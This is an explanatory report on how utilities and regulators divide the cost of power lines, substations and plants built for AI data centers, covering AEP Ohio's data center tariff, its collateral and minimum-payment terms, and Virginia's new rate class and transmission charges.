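# Who pays for the power grid that AI needs, and what that does to competition among AI developers

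## How the cost of the electric grid is divided among customers

AI data centers are buildings full of computer chips that train and run AI models. The largest ones now planned will each draw about as much electricity as a mid-sized city, and supplying one takes high-voltage lines, substations and often a new power plant. In the United States, a utility usually pays for much of this equipment up front and recovers the money from its customers over several decades. Regulators decide how to divide this cost between the data center and the households and businesses that share the grid, which affects household bills. Their decision may also affect competition among AI developers, because utilities increasingly want a long-term, well-secured promise of payment before they build, and some companies can provide one much more cheaply than others.

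The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, collected forecasts of the new demand in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). PJM Interconnection, which runs the high-voltage grid in all or part of thirteen states from New Jersey to Illinois, expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centers. (A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) AES Ohio, a utility in the region, expects its peak demand to nearly triple by 2032.

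Nobody knows how much of this demand will arrive. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer looking for power has good reason to apply to several utilities at once and build at only one site, so one project can appear in several forecasts. The paper also notes that a large data center can often be built in one to two years, while new power plants and lines typically take three to seven. A utility that wants to be ready therefore has to commit money before it knows which customers will come.

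### From a utility's costs to a household's bill

A utility has a local monopoly over its wires, so a state commission sets its prices. The commission does this in a rate case, a court-like proceeding in which the utility files its costs and consumer advocates, large customers and others contest them. The commission first settles the revenue requirement, the total that the utility may collect in a year:

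revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed return)

The rate base is the money the utility has spent on lines, plants and other equipment now in service, minus the depreciation already charged. The allowed return is a percentage of the rate base and covers interest to lenders and profit to shareholders. If a utility spends $400 million on a line, depreciates it over 40 years and earns a 7 percent return, customers pay $10 million of depreciation and $28 million of return in the first year. The return shrinks as the line depreciates, but customers pay about $970 million over the 40 years, not counting taxes and upkeep. After ten years, $300 million of the original cost is still unpaid. If the customer the utility built the line for has left by then, or never came, the line is a stranded asset, and somebody else may have to pay the remaining cost.

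Next the commission divides the revenue requirement among classes of customer, such as residential, commercial and industrial. The guiding principle, called cost causation, is that those who cause a cost should pay it. The commission sorts costs into pools and divides each pool using a measure that approximates what causes those costs. It divides fuel costs by energy use, in kilowatt-hours. Power plants and transmission lines have to be big enough for the busiest hours of the year, so the commission divides their cost largely by each class's share of demand in those hours. It divides the cost of meters and billing by the number of customers.

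As Xie and colleagues explain, the problem is that the cost pools do not usually separate new equipment from old. If a utility builds a line this year for one data center, its cost goes into the same pool as the cost of a line from 1975, and every customer class pays its usual share of both.

### Which parts of the grid a data center uses

Electricity travels from power plants over transmission lines to substations, then over lower-voltage distribution lines to homes. Households use all of this equipment. A very large data center usually connects directly at transmission voltage and makes little or no use of neighborhood poles and transformers, so it pays little toward them. Data centers and households share the costs of generation and transmission, so that is where a cost shift can occur, meaning that one group of customers pays costs that another group caused.

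A power line that serves only a data center is easy to charge to that data center. The cost of upgrades deeper in the network is harder to assign, because they may also relieve congestion for other customers, and the parties argue over what the utility would have built anyway. Who pays for power plants depends on the state. In Louisiana and Georgia, the utility owns power plants, and a plant it builds for a data center can enter the rate base. In Ohio, customers can buy power from competing suppliers, so the plants stay out of the utility's rate base, but the extra demand can still raise wholesale prices for everyone.

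### A worked example

A hypothetical utility has a million households as its only customers, and each uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Its plants and lines cost $1 billion a year, so each household pays $1,000, or 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. (The example leaves out fuel, which each customer pays for according to use.) A company then requests 250 megawatts for a data center. Running near full capacity, the data center would use 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a fifth as much as all the households together.

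If the utility has spare capacity and needs only a new line and substation, which cost $80 million a year, it spreads $1.08 billion over 12 billion kilowatt-hours and the price falls to 9 cents. If the system is full and the utility must also build a power plant, the new equipment costs $320 million a year in all. That is 16 cents for every kilowatt-hour the data center uses, compared with the old average of 10, so the price rises to 11 cents. If the utility builds all of this and the data center never comes, the households pay the whole $1.32 billion, or 13.2 cents per kilowatt-hour.

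So far the example divides costs by energy use. If a commission instead divides them by share of peak demand, the data center pays less, because its demand is steadier than that of households. According to Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond the Headlines*, a data center's average demand is 80 to 90 percent of its peak, while a household's is 30 to 40 percent. If the million households together peak at 2,250 megawatts, the data center makes up a tenth of the peak and pays a tenth of the cost, even though it uses a sixth of the energy.

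| Case | Yearly cost of plants and lines | Household bill, cost divided by energy | Household bill, cost divided by peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1,000 million | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| It arrives and needs little new equipment | $1,080 million | $900 | $972 |
| It arrives and needs a new power plant | $1,320 million | $1,100 | $1,188 |
| The utility builds the plant and it never arrives | $1,320 million | $1,320 | $1,320 |

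Households break even when the data center's payments equal the cost it adds. That happens at $200 million a year of new equipment if costs are divided by energy use, and at about $111 million if they are divided by peak demand. A data center that needed $150 million a year of new equipment would therefore save each household $42 under the energy rule and cost it $35 under the peak rule. Parties to a rate case fight hard over the allocation formula because it can determine whether households gain or lose.

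Bertolacini and colleagues at the consulting firm E3 ran a similar exercise with realistic costs for a 100-megawatt data center in Virginia, in a study paid for by the data center company CloudHQ. In the central case, the data center paid $37 million more than it cost to serve over the life of the equipment. With a more expensive mix of power plants, it paid $92 million less than it cost to serve. As in the invented example, whether the data center covered its costs depended on what the utility had to build. The calculation left out any effect of the new demand on wholesale prices across the region.

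### The terms utilities write to protect other customers

A tariff, in this field, is the published and regulator-approved set of prices and terms on which a utility serves a class of customers. It has nothing to do with import duties. Many utilities have recently written a large-load tariff for very big new customers; Bertolacini and colleagues cite a count from March 2026 of 25 utilities in 19 states with tariffs specific to data centers. Others negotiate a special contract with a single customer, which the regulator approves and which often stays partly secret. The same few terms recur in both:

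- Contract capacity is the maximum power, in megawatts, that the customer reserves.
- The contract term is the number of years for which the customer commits, often ten to twenty.
- A minimum-take clause makes the customer pay for a set share of its contract capacity whether or not it uses it.
- Collateral is cash, a bank letter of credit or a guarantee that the utility can draw on if the customer does not pay.
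- An exit fee is a payment that lets the customer end the contract early.
- A contribution in aid of construction is a customer's payment toward the equipment that connects it, which keeps that cost out of other customers' rates.

In the worked example, a contract that made the absent data center pay 75 percent of the $320 million would lower the household bill from $1,320 to $1,080, but only while the contract ran and the data center's builder could pay. Bertolacini and colleagues also modeled a data center that never shows up, and found a loss of $415 million under Virginia's older terms and $57 million under a new large-load tariff. The smaller figure assumes that the builder pays its minimum charges. A bankrupt builder might not, and the utility would then have only the collateral.

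Overly strict terms, such as excessive collateral requirements, can drive away a customer whose payments would have lowered everyone's rates, as in the second row of the table.

### Who regulates what

The Federal Power Act splits the regulation of electricity between the federal government and the states. FERC regulates transmission in interstate commerce and wholesale sales (sales to utilities and other resellers), except for wholesale sales within the main Texas grid. States regulate retail sales, power plants and local distribution, and they decide where developers may build. A data center that buys electricity for its own use is a retail customer, however large it is, so a state commission approves its tariff and decides how to divide costs among customer classes.

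Federal and state regulation both affect who pays for a new transmission line. The line's owner adds the cost to its transmission revenue requirement, which FERC oversees. Rules on file with FERC divide that sum among the utilities and cooperatives that use the transmission system, sometimes across a wide region. Each state commission then decides how the utilities it regulates recover their shares from households, businesses and data centers.

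Costs can therefore shift between utilities as well as between customer classes, and a state's tariff applies only to shifts between classes. Buckeye, a power cooperative, told FERC that a retail tariff can protect the utility that signs up the data center, and that utility's other customers, while neighboring utilities stay exposed to the cost of a line nobody needs. The Kansas commission raised the same problem about its own large-load plan. States also struggle to identify which transmission costs data centers cause. Iowa's chief utility regulator told a joint meeting with FERC in February 2026 that without that information "we can't assign the cost to the causer."

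The limits of federal authority are still in dispute. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to consider standard rules for connecting large customers to the transmission system, including whether those customers should pay the full cost of the upgrades they need (FERC, *Docket No. RM26-4-000*). State regulators saw this as a threat to their own powers. FERC responded in June 2026 with orders to six regional grid operators about how they study large customers and account for the cost, but it expressly declined to claim new jurisdiction over the connections themselves, according to the law firm White & Case. In October 2026 it rejected most of a PJM plan for large customers. Part of that plan would have let PJM cut power to large customers without matching new generation, and *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC thought this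 intruded on state authority.

### Who signs the utility contract

Minimum payments and collateral bind whoever signs with the utility, and that is not always the company whose models run in the building.

The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and on most lists Meta and Oracle. A hyperscaler that builds its own data center signs its own agreements for power, usually through a subsidiary. Amazon, for example, has a construction agreement with AES Ohio. For Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, Entergy Louisiana is adding three gas-fired units totaling about 2.26 gigawatts, and Xie and colleagues report that Meta has contracted to cover their revenue requirement. Meta also trains its own models, so in this case the AI developer and the utility's customer are the same company.

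Independent builders are companies other than hyperscalers that build data centers and rent out the space or the computing power. The builder normally signs the contract with the utility, even if its tenant is far richer. Some sites also generate power themselves. The campus that the builder Crusoe developed for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, has both a grid connection and on-site generation arranged by the developer, with permits for roughly 360 megawatts of gas turbines.

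A neocloud, such as CoreWeave, is an independent builder that specializes in renting out AI chips. It signs the utility contract at a site it owns. When it leases the building, the landlord usually holds that contract and the neocloud owes rent, so two companies with quite different creditworthiness can stand between the utility and the AI developer.

An AI developer that rents data center space or chips usually has no contract with the utility. Its rent covers the electricity and as much of the cost of any minimum payment or bank guarantee as the landlord can pass on.

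## Ohio's data center tariff: paying for power whether or not it is used

In March 2023 AEP Ohio, the state's largest electric utility, stopped signing contracts with new data centers in central Ohio because the transmission lines into the Columbus area had no capacity left for them. The freeze lasted until July 2025. Since then, a company that wants a large connection has had to commit for up to twelve years and pay for most of the capacity it reserves, even if it doesn't use it. It must also have a very strong balance sheet or post collateral. AEP Ohio counted the projects that remained at each step, which provides some evidence of how such terms affect the number of projects waiting to connect.

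Kamran Ali, an AEP transmission planner, testified that central Ohio's total demand peaked at about 4,000 megawatts in 2023, that data centers had already signed for another 4,000 by 2030, and that developers had proposed 30,000 more (Evans, 2025, *Ohio regulators turn down appeal, OK utility’s data center billing plan*). In May 2024 AEP Ohio asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) for a separate data center tariff, arguing that it needed new terms before it could build.

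### Two rival settlements

Utility cases often end in a settlement among the parties, which the commission can accept, change or reject. This case produced two, and PUCO (2025) lists who signed each. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Sidecat (a Meta subsidiary), the trade group Data Center Coalition, several power suppliers and the energy group of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association filed the first on October 10, 2024. AEP Ohio filed the second two weeks later with the commission's staff, Walmart, a group representing low-income households, and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state agency that represents residential customers. Manufacturers were on both sides, because another of their coalitions, the Ohio Energy Group, also signed with AEP Ohio.

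The technology companies accepted a minimum payment in principle. According to AEP, they offered 75 percent, compared with 85 percent in the utility's version. Their settlement started at 50 megawatts rather than 25, had a more gradual ramp and easier exit terms, and covered all electricity-intensive customers rather than only data centers. For a 500-megawatt site, the ten-point difference in the minimum comes to about $4 million a year at current transmission prices. That is little for companies of this size, so they probably cared more about the length of the commitment and the precedent.

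Each side challenged the legitimacy of the other's settlement as well as its terms. The Data Center Coalition (2024) pointed out that most parties to the case had signed its settlement, and that most of the signers did not run data centers. In AEP's *Statement Regarding the Unsupported Data Center Stipulation* (2024), AEP Ohio's president, Marc Reitter, said that offering a settlement without the support of either the commission's staff or the utility was unprecedented. Jereme Kent, chief executive of an energy company on the coalition's side, also called AEP Ohio's settlement unprecedented. In a statement from One Power (2024), Kent complained that the utility had presented no objective data and had not explained why it needed help paying for existing lines.

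The existing lines had no spare room. When AEP Ohio studied the projects in its queue a year later, it found it could serve none of them without new regional lines. Kent's objection would be a good one if there had been room, because a new customer would then help pay for the existing lines.

Ohio's utilities commission voted 5–0 for AEP Ohio's version on July 9, 2025 (PUCO, 2025). It reasoned that the settlement would protect other customers from the cost of underused lines, and it ordered the utility to end the freeze. The Data Center Coalition and the manufacturers asked for a rehearing, which the commission refused in September.

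### The charge of discrimination

The coalition argued that the tariff unlawfully discriminates against data centers because of their line of business. The commission answered that "actual, material differences" in the service data centers need justify treating them separately.

AEP Ohio's tariff book sets different terms for data centers and other large customers. Suppose a steelworks and a data center each reserve 200 megawatts at transmission voltage. Both pay $6.74 a month for each kilowatt of transmission service. The steelworks signs for at least a year, though AEP Ohio may ask for longer, and can then leave on 30 days' notice. It must pay for at least about 60 percent of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. The data center must pay for at least 85 percent for at least eight years, plus the ramp-up period, and may have to post collateral.

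The commission's case for this difference rests on data centers as a group, because they arrived together in one part of the state and asked for several times that area's existing demand. A single 200-megawatt data center would not justify the difference, since a customer of that size needs the same wires whatever it makes. The commission's argument is a reasonable ground for special terms in central Ohio, but a weaker one for the rest of AEP Ohio's territory, where the same tariff applies. The rival settlement would have avoided this problem by covering all very large users, and some manufacturers were willing to accept its milder terms for themselves.

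### The terms of the tariff

The tariff, Schedule DCT in AEP Ohio's tariff book for September (AEP Ohio, 2026), applies to data centers with a peak demand above 25 megawatts. Smaller buildings at one location count together, so a developer cannot avoid the tariff by dividing a campus into 20-megawatt pieces.

A developer first asks AEP Ohio to study its site, which the developer must own, lease or hold an option on. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets the study fee at $10,000 for a request below 50 megawatts, $50,000 for one below 100, and $100,000 for anything larger. AEP Ohio then offers two contracts, which the developer must sign within 60 days or lose its place. One requires the developer to repay the full cost of the local equipment if it cancels the project or delays it by more than a year. The other is the long-term contract for service.

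The service contract covers a ramp of up to four years, while the data center fills up, plus eight more years. During the ramp, the customer must reserve at least 50 percent of its final capacity in the first year, then 65, 80 and 90 percent, and pay for at least 85 percent of the amount reserved each year. After the ramp, the minimum depends on contract capacity. A customer with up to 75 megawatts pays for at least 15 megawatts plus 85 percent of everything above 25. For a larger customer, the minimum is 57.5 megawatts plus everything above 75, capped at 85 percent of contract capacity. The cap applies above about 117 megawatts.

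| Contract capacity | Minimum after the ramp | Share of contract |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 36.25 MW | 72.5% |
| 75 MW | 57.5 MW | 76.7% |
| 100 MW | 82.5 MW | 82.5% |
| 500 MW | 425 MW | 85% |

The sliding scale favors small companies over large ones that build small sites, because AEP Ohio adds together all the new capacity of companies under common ownership. A customer also pays for at least 85 percent of its highest monthly peak in the previous 11 months.

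The 85 percent minimum applies to a data center's monthly peak in kilowatts, on which AEP Ohio charges for its wires. Customers buy the electricity itself separately. News reports often describe the rule as a promise to pay for electricity, however. WYSU (2025), a public radio station, reported that data centers must pay for 85 percent of the energy they predict they will use. An idle 500-megawatt data center would owe AEP Ohio a minimum of about $35 million a year. If it ran at an average of 425 megawatts and paid a hypothetical 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, it would spend about $186 million a year on electricity.

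A data center that runs as planned exceeds the minimum and pays nothing extra. The rule costs a customer money when its project is late, turns out smaller than promised or closes. A customer that never starts service appears to lose the benefit of the ramp too, because AEP Ohio bills it on its contract capacity in every month of the initial term unless the two agree otherwise.

The customer can end the contract early only after five full years beyond the ramp, and must pay a fee equal to 36 months of minimum charges. Exactly three years of the initial term remain at that point, so leaving saves no money compared with staying and using no power.

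A customer that has reserved more capacity than it needs can ask AEP Ohio to transfer up to 25 percent of its reserved capacity to another data center. The recipient must meet the collateral rule and pay for any new equipment, and both companies must attest that neither paid the other for the capacity itself. This prevents developers from reserving grid connections to sell them at a profit.

The tariff also limits how data centers can save on transmission. AEP Ohio runs a pilot program that bases a customer's transmission bill on its demand in the single hour when the regional system peaks, so a customer that powers down in that hour pays very little. New data centers cannot join the program, but they can reserve less capacity if they generate some of their own power and have equipment that instantly cuts their demand if the generators fail.

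### Collateral for a 500-megawatt site

AEP Ohio requires customers to post collateral equal to half of their total minimum charges over the contract, unless they meet two conditions. They need credit ratings of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's, which are three steps above the lowest investment grade. They also need cash and cash equivalents of more than ten times the collateral otherwise required. A guarantee counts as collateral only if it comes from a parent or affiliate that meets both conditions.

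The minimum charges below are for a 500-megawatt site with a four-year ramp. The calculation uses the transmission price in force since April 2026, $6.74 per kilowatt per month, plus $26,800 a month in fixed charges, and leaves out smaller surcharges.

| Year of service | Capacity reserved | Minimum billed | Minimum charges for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 MW | 212.5 MW | $17.5 million |
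| 2 | 325 MW | 276.25 MW | $22.7 million |
| 3 | 400 MW | 340 MW | $27.8 million |
| 4 | 450 MW | 382.5 MW | $31.3 million |
| 5 to 12, each | 500 MW | 425 MW | $34.7 million |

The total is about $377 million, so the collateral is about $188 million. A company with the right ratings would also need about $1.9 billion in cash to be exempt.

The $188 million is modest beside the billions of dollars that a 500-megawatt data center and its chips cost, but the timing makes it more of a burden. AEP Ohio requires the security within 30 days of signing and begins to release it only once the data center is running. A builder that signed in January 2026 for power in late 2031 would have to keep the full amount in place for almost six years before receiving any power. A company that passes both tests would post no security for an identical site. A later section covers how builders without the ratings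 obtain security and what they pay for it.

The collateral also protects other customers less over time, because each year of on-time payment reduces it by a year's minimum charges. At that rate, it would reach zero during the seventh year of service, leaving five years of payments, about $173 million, unsecured, although AEP Ohio can reassess a customer whose finances change.

A second gap is that the $6.74 price is an average over old and new lines, so a data center that needs an expensive line could fulfill its contract and still pay less than it costs to serve. The tariff deals much better with customers that leave than with this case. The Data Center Coalition made a related objection, that AEP Ohio never produced a formal study showing that the tariff would make users pay the actual cost of upgrades.

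### From 30,000 megawatts to 5,642

Before the tariff, AEP Ohio counted more than 30,000 megawatts of inquiries. By September 8, 2025, the deadline for paying the study fee, developers had formally requested 13,022.7 megawatts at 36 sites. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* cites the utility's February 2026 letter to the commission, which reported that customers had signed for 5,642 megawatts under the tariff. Customers had signed for another 12,219 megawatts before it took effect. Those earlier contracts cover about two thirds of the total megawatts under contract and keep their old lengths, collateral terms and 60 percent minimum.

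The 5,642 megawatts are the total under signed contracts, and some of the customers that signed may not have posted collateral by the time of the letter. AEP Ohio planned to send out contracts in late November, so a customer that took the full 60 days to sign and the 30 more allowed for collateral could have posted it as late as about February 19, a week after the letter.

AEP Ohio sees the fall as proof that the tariff works. Its economic development director, Zach Miller, says the rules separate real projects from "tire kickers" (Tomich, 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*). The manufacturers dispute the starting figure of 30,000 megawatts. Their association's president, Ryan Augsburger, calls it a claim for the media that AEP Ohio never used for planning (The Marietta Times, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*).

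The first fall, from 30,000 megawatts to 13,000, most likely happened because speculative requests dropped out. At that stage a developer needed only a site and at most $100,000, which would not stop anyone able to build a data center. Duplicate inquiries for the same project would also have dropped out. Some weaker companies may have left too, since the collateral rule was already public.

The second fall, from 13,000 to 5,642, is much harder to read. This was the step at which developers had to accept the minimum payments and find security, so a shortage of credit could explain it. But it was also when they learned how long they would wait. In a letter to customers in November 2025, AEP Ohio (2025) estimated that power would arrive in late 2031 for about two thirds of the requested capacity and in 2033 for the rest. A rich company with a sound project might well have taken it to another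 state. (New Project Media gives in-service dates by 2030 for the projects that signed, which does not fit the November estimate.)

The figures by location suggest that delay was not the only reason customers signed for less capacity than they had requested. In central Ohio, they signed for about half of the requested capacity, 4,842 of 9,808 megawatts. Elsewhere in AEP Ohio's territory they signed for a quarter, 800 of 3,215 megawatts, even though all of those sites had the earlier date of 2031. The contract terms were the same everywhere. Large data centers already cluster around Columbus. The sites elsewhere may have been more speculative, or their developers may have had less money.

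Deciding between these explanations would require the applicants' names and credit ratings. AEP Ohio's November letter identifies projects only by group, and the February figures give totals by region. The public figures therefore do not show which companies left, or whether those that signed were hyperscalers, independent builders with a strong backer or someone else.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement that contained the collateral rule, then challenged the commission's order. They evidently thought the tariff as a whole would cost them more than they stood to gain. This indirect evidence makes it unlikely that the hyperscalers sought the Ohio terms to keep competitors out. The collateral rule could still give them an advantage if it burdens weaker rivals more.

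### The appeal, and the case against strict terms

The manufacturers challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court in November 2025. Their association asked, "Which type of business is next on the utility's chopping block?" They also argued that the commission had relied on speculation about future demand, and that AEP Ohio had frozen new connections in 2023 without first getting the commission's approval. The case was still pending in February 2026, and the tariff remained in force in September.

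Prabhakar (2025) argues against the tariff on economic grounds in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge*, a paper for the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Columbus. The argument starts from Ramsey pricing, the principle that a utility should recover its fixed costs mostly from customers who will not change their behavior when the price rises, because this distorts behavior least. Households cannot easily move, while a data center can go to another state or build its own power plant. If AEP Ohio charges data centers too much, Prabhakar argues, they will leave, and households will pay for lines that the utility builds anyway.

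The principle is sound economics, but it conflicts with cost causation. Taken literally, it would make households pay for lines built for data centers because households cannot avoid the charge. The claim that the tariff drives data centers to generate their own power also looks doubtful. Prabhakar puts power from large gas plants at $39 to $56 per megawatt-hour and power from small on-site turbines at $67 to $112, a gap of at least $11. Even for a 500-megawatt data center that only ever runs at half its capacity, the 85 percent minimum raises the transmission cost by about $6.50 per megawatt-hour, which is not enough to close the gap.

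The wait for a grid connection is a better explanation for on-site power than the tariff. Prabhakar estimates that a turbine can start within 12 to 18 months, while a grid connection takes four to five years. Prabhakar accepts that this delay is a problem apart from the tariff.

Whether AEP Ohio will build the lines anyway is still in dispute. The utility told the commission that the smaller, signed total would go into regional transmission planning. Augsburger says AEP has not lowered the forecast it gives to PJM. If so, the tariff has shown which customers are willing to commit but has not yet saved anyone the cost of planning for the others.

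### Buying electricity for data centers separately

Schedule DCT initially protected against the cost of wires but left a risk in the supply of electricity. Ohio customers who do not choose a supplier get a default rate, and AEP Ohio buys the power for them at auction. A large data center that joined the default rate, perhaps because its own supplier had failed, could suddenly add as much consumption as several hundred thousand households. Suppliers bidding in the auction would have reason to raise their prices to cover that risk, and households on the default rate would pay more.

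The commission addressed this in an order on August 5, 2026. A data center must now give 180 days' notice before it takes default service, and AEP Ohio then buys its power separately. The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026) quotes the commission's assurance that the data center will bear the entire cost. If a data center arrives without notice, AEP Ohio takes collateral and buys power on the spot market at the data center's expense. These interim rules keep data centers out of the household auction but cannot stop new demand from raising wholesale prices across the region.

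### SB Energy's 10.4-gigawatt project

In October 2026, American Electric Power added a 10.4-gigawatt Ohio data center to its contracted demand, according to *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026). The project, developed by the SoftBank company SB Energy, is far larger than all the projects that had signed under the tariff by February combined. AEP Ohio's customers together have peaked at between 8 and 10.5 gigawatts in recent years, so this one site could draw as much power as all of them.

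*PJM plans to study SoftBank's Ohio AI project under state agreement approach* (Howland, 2026) describes what appears to be the same project. The project, which SoftBank calls Flagship, combines the data center with about 10.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and new 765-kilovolt lines that AEP Ohio would build. It also seems to be at the Piketon site that federal officials promoted that month as possibly the world's largest data center (Steffen, 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*). SoftBank is a major investor in OpenAI, but it is not clear which AI developers will use the site.

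It is also unclear who will pay for the lines. Under PJM's state agreement approach, a state volunteers to pay for a transmission project that serves its own policy, so customers in other states do not share the cost. This keeps the cost in Ohio but does not determine how much SoftBank and AEP Ohio's other customers would each pay. Applied to 10.4 gigawatts, the ordinary collateral formula would require about $3.9 billion in security. An exemption would require about $39 billion in cash, as well as the two credit ratings.

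## Virginia and federal regulators: who pays for transmission lines and substations

AEP Ohio's tariff still charges data centers an average price for old and new transmission lines. Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, is taking a different approach for some new equipment. On July 31, 2026, its regulators ordered Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, to make data centers pay directly for certain substations and lines that connect them to the grid. Six weeks earlier, federal regulators had told six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers.

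### Why transmission costs are hard to assign

Most transmission lines connect to the network at both ends, and electricity spreads over every available path, so a line that a utility builds because of one data center also carries power for other customers. Engineers can calculate which lines would overload if a particular data center connected. Identifying which data centers caused an overload is much harder when ten connect at the same time and any eight would have produced the same overload.

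Dominion avoids the problem by pooling its transmission costs and dividing them among customer classes according to each class's share of demand at the system's twelve monthly peaks, a method called 12CP (for twelve coincident peaks). These shares are easy to measure, but they have little to do with who made a new line necessary. Customers can also avoid costs under this method. In an example from FERC (2020), a city that runs its own generators during the monthly peak can reduce or eliminate its share of the network's cost, which the other customers then have to cover.

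The hypothetical utility from the first section shows how a household ends up paying for a line it didn't need. The utility serves a million households, and its new 250-megawatt data center makes up a tenth of peak demand. Suppose the existing transmission network costs $150 million a year, or $150 per household. The data center needs its own substation and connecting line, which together cost $200 million. Its demand also overloads the wider network, which then needs a $400 million regional line. With a 7 percent return and depreciation over 40 years, the substation and connecting line add $19 million to the first year's costs, and the regional line adds $38 million.

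| Case | Data center pays per year | Each household pays per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | – | $150.00 |
| It needs only its own substation and line | $16.9 million | $152.10 |
| It also needs the regional line | $20.7 million | $186.30 |
| Same, but it pays the $200 million for its own equipment up front | $18.8 million | $169.20 |
| Same, but it pays for all the new equipment through its rates, plus a tenth of the old network | $72 million | $135.00 |

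When the data center needs only its own substation and line, each household pays $17.10 toward equipment it will never use. The household's bill rises by just $2.10, though, because the data center takes on a tenth of the cost of the old network. When the data center also needs a regional line, that line causes most of the increase in household bills. Charging the data center for its own equipment then removes less than half of the increase.

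In the last row, households pay less than before the data center came. A data center company could reasonably object that it is paying for its own lines and everyone else's.

### Virginia's rate class for large users

The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025), issued on November 25, created a separate rate class, GS-5, for Dominion's largest customers. It covers sites that reserve or use at least 25 megawatts and whose average demand is at least 75 percent of their peak. Unlike AEP Ohio's tariff, it applies to any business that meets these criteria, which makes it less open to the charge that it discriminates against data centers.

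The class takes effect on January 1, 2027. New customers must sign 14-year contracts, which include up to four years to ramp up. They pay transmission and distribution charges on at least 85 percent of their contract capacity and generation charges on at least 60 percent. The generation minimum also applies to new customers that buy their electricity from another supplier, because the commission accepted that Dominion has to plan power plants for customers that might switch. A customer that leaves early owes the minimum charges for the rest of the contract, unless another customer takes over some of its capacity.

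Existing customers keep their old contract lengths, but the minimum charges apply to many of them. Customers that Dominion served before 2016 are exempt. In Ohio, by contrast, every contract signed before the tariff kept its lower minimum charge.

Dominion requires collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, reduced by up to 70 percent for customers with good credit. For a 500-megawatt site, a customer would post between $225 million and $750 million, depending on its credit. The same site in Ohio requires either about $188 million or nothing. A larger sum makes sense in Virginia because the contract is longer and covers power plants as well as wires. Virginia also avoids Ohio's all-or-nothing cutoff. But the gap between the strongest and weakest customers for a site this size is $525 million, nearly three times Ohio's.

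Like Ohio's, these terms do little about the cost of an expensive line built for a data center that runs as planned. They also expire after 14 years, when a line depreciated over 40 years still has 65 percent of its original cost outstanding.

The commission had evidence that large users were paying too little for transmission. Dominion's cost study calculated the return it earned from each customer class, which is what the class paid beyond its share of running costs, as a percentage of the value of the equipment assigned to it. On transmission, Dominion earned 3.01 percent from the customers moving into the GS-5 class, the lowest return from any class except outdoor lighting. It earned 22.41 percent from the large customers staying in the older GS-4 class. These figures depend on the method, and the study did not use the 12CP method that sets Dominion's transmission rates. The commission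 acknowledged this and told Dominion to bring alternatives to its next transmission case.

The commission also reduced the data center spending that Dominion could include in rates for 2026 and 2027. Dominion had used its full forecast, but the commission counted only projects with signed service agreements or with construction letters signed or pending. This keeps households from paying in advance for data centers that may never be built. If more are built than the commission counted, Dominion can recover the extra spending later.

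### The 2026 dispute

Dominion recovers transmission costs through a separate line on customers' bills, Rider T1, which it adjusts every year. State law gives the commission three months to decide each adjustment, and most of these cases attract little attention. In 2026 Dominion asked for about $1.5 billion, and Governor Abigail Spanberger's administration took the unusual step of joining the case.

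It wanted a "but-for" test, under which a data center would pay for any line the utility would not have built without that data center. According to press reports collected in *Governor Spanberger Calls on Data Centers to Pay for New Transmission Infrastructure* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2026), the test's supporters include the commission's staff, an electric cooperative and the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group.

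The administration also wanted to replace 12CP with a formula that counts average use as well as peak demand. In the example above, the data center makes up a tenth of the peak but uses a sixth of the energy, so the formula would charge it between a tenth and a sixth of the costs. Dominion already uses this formula in North Carolina. According to Utility Dive, one of its analysts agreed at the hearing that the formula was reasonable but preferred 12CP for Virginia.

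Andrew Major, a lawyer for the commission's staff, told the July hearing that whichever formula the commission chose, there would remain "a glaring cross-class subsidization occurring to the benefit of new GS-5 customers." As the worked example shows, any formula that divides a single pool among all customers makes households pay for part of a line that only a data center uses. The data center's payments toward the old network can make up for this, but the 3.01 percent return suggests that in Dominion's case they did not.

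The technology companies argued against mandatory charges. Google's representative, Will Cleveland, said it was too early to judge, since most of the terms of GS-5, which the commission had created to prevent cost shifts, had not yet taken effect. Microsoft's lawyer argued that the commission had not opened the case to reconsider how it assigns costs, and that three months was too short to do so, according to States Newsroom's *SCC considers making data centers shoulder more of the cost* (2026). Google and Amazon also proposed letting data centers choose whether to pay for their own connections up front.

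Google's argument is the weakest of these. GS-5 makes a data center pay for capacity it doesn't use, and the 85 percent minimum raises large users' share of the pool, but neither takes a dedicated substation out of the pool. Waiting a few years would not change that. The voluntary payments have a similar flaw, because the data centers with the most expensive connections have the least reason to volunteer unless they get something in return. Aton (2026) reports in *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers* that Amazon asked for the right to pay for its own infrastructure in exchange for a faster connection.

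Microsoft's complaint about the schedule was stronger. John Farmer of the state attorney general's consumer office generally supported direct charges but told the hearing that they might need further analysis, particularly on whether to charge an individual customer or the whole GS-5 class.

### The order of July 31

The commission ordered Dominion to require a contribution in aid of construction for "direct connect" facilities, the substations and lines that join a new or expanding large customer to the main transmission network. According to TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links*, the customer will pay the cost of these facilities up front, minus the revenue Dominion expects from the customer's ordinary transmission charges.

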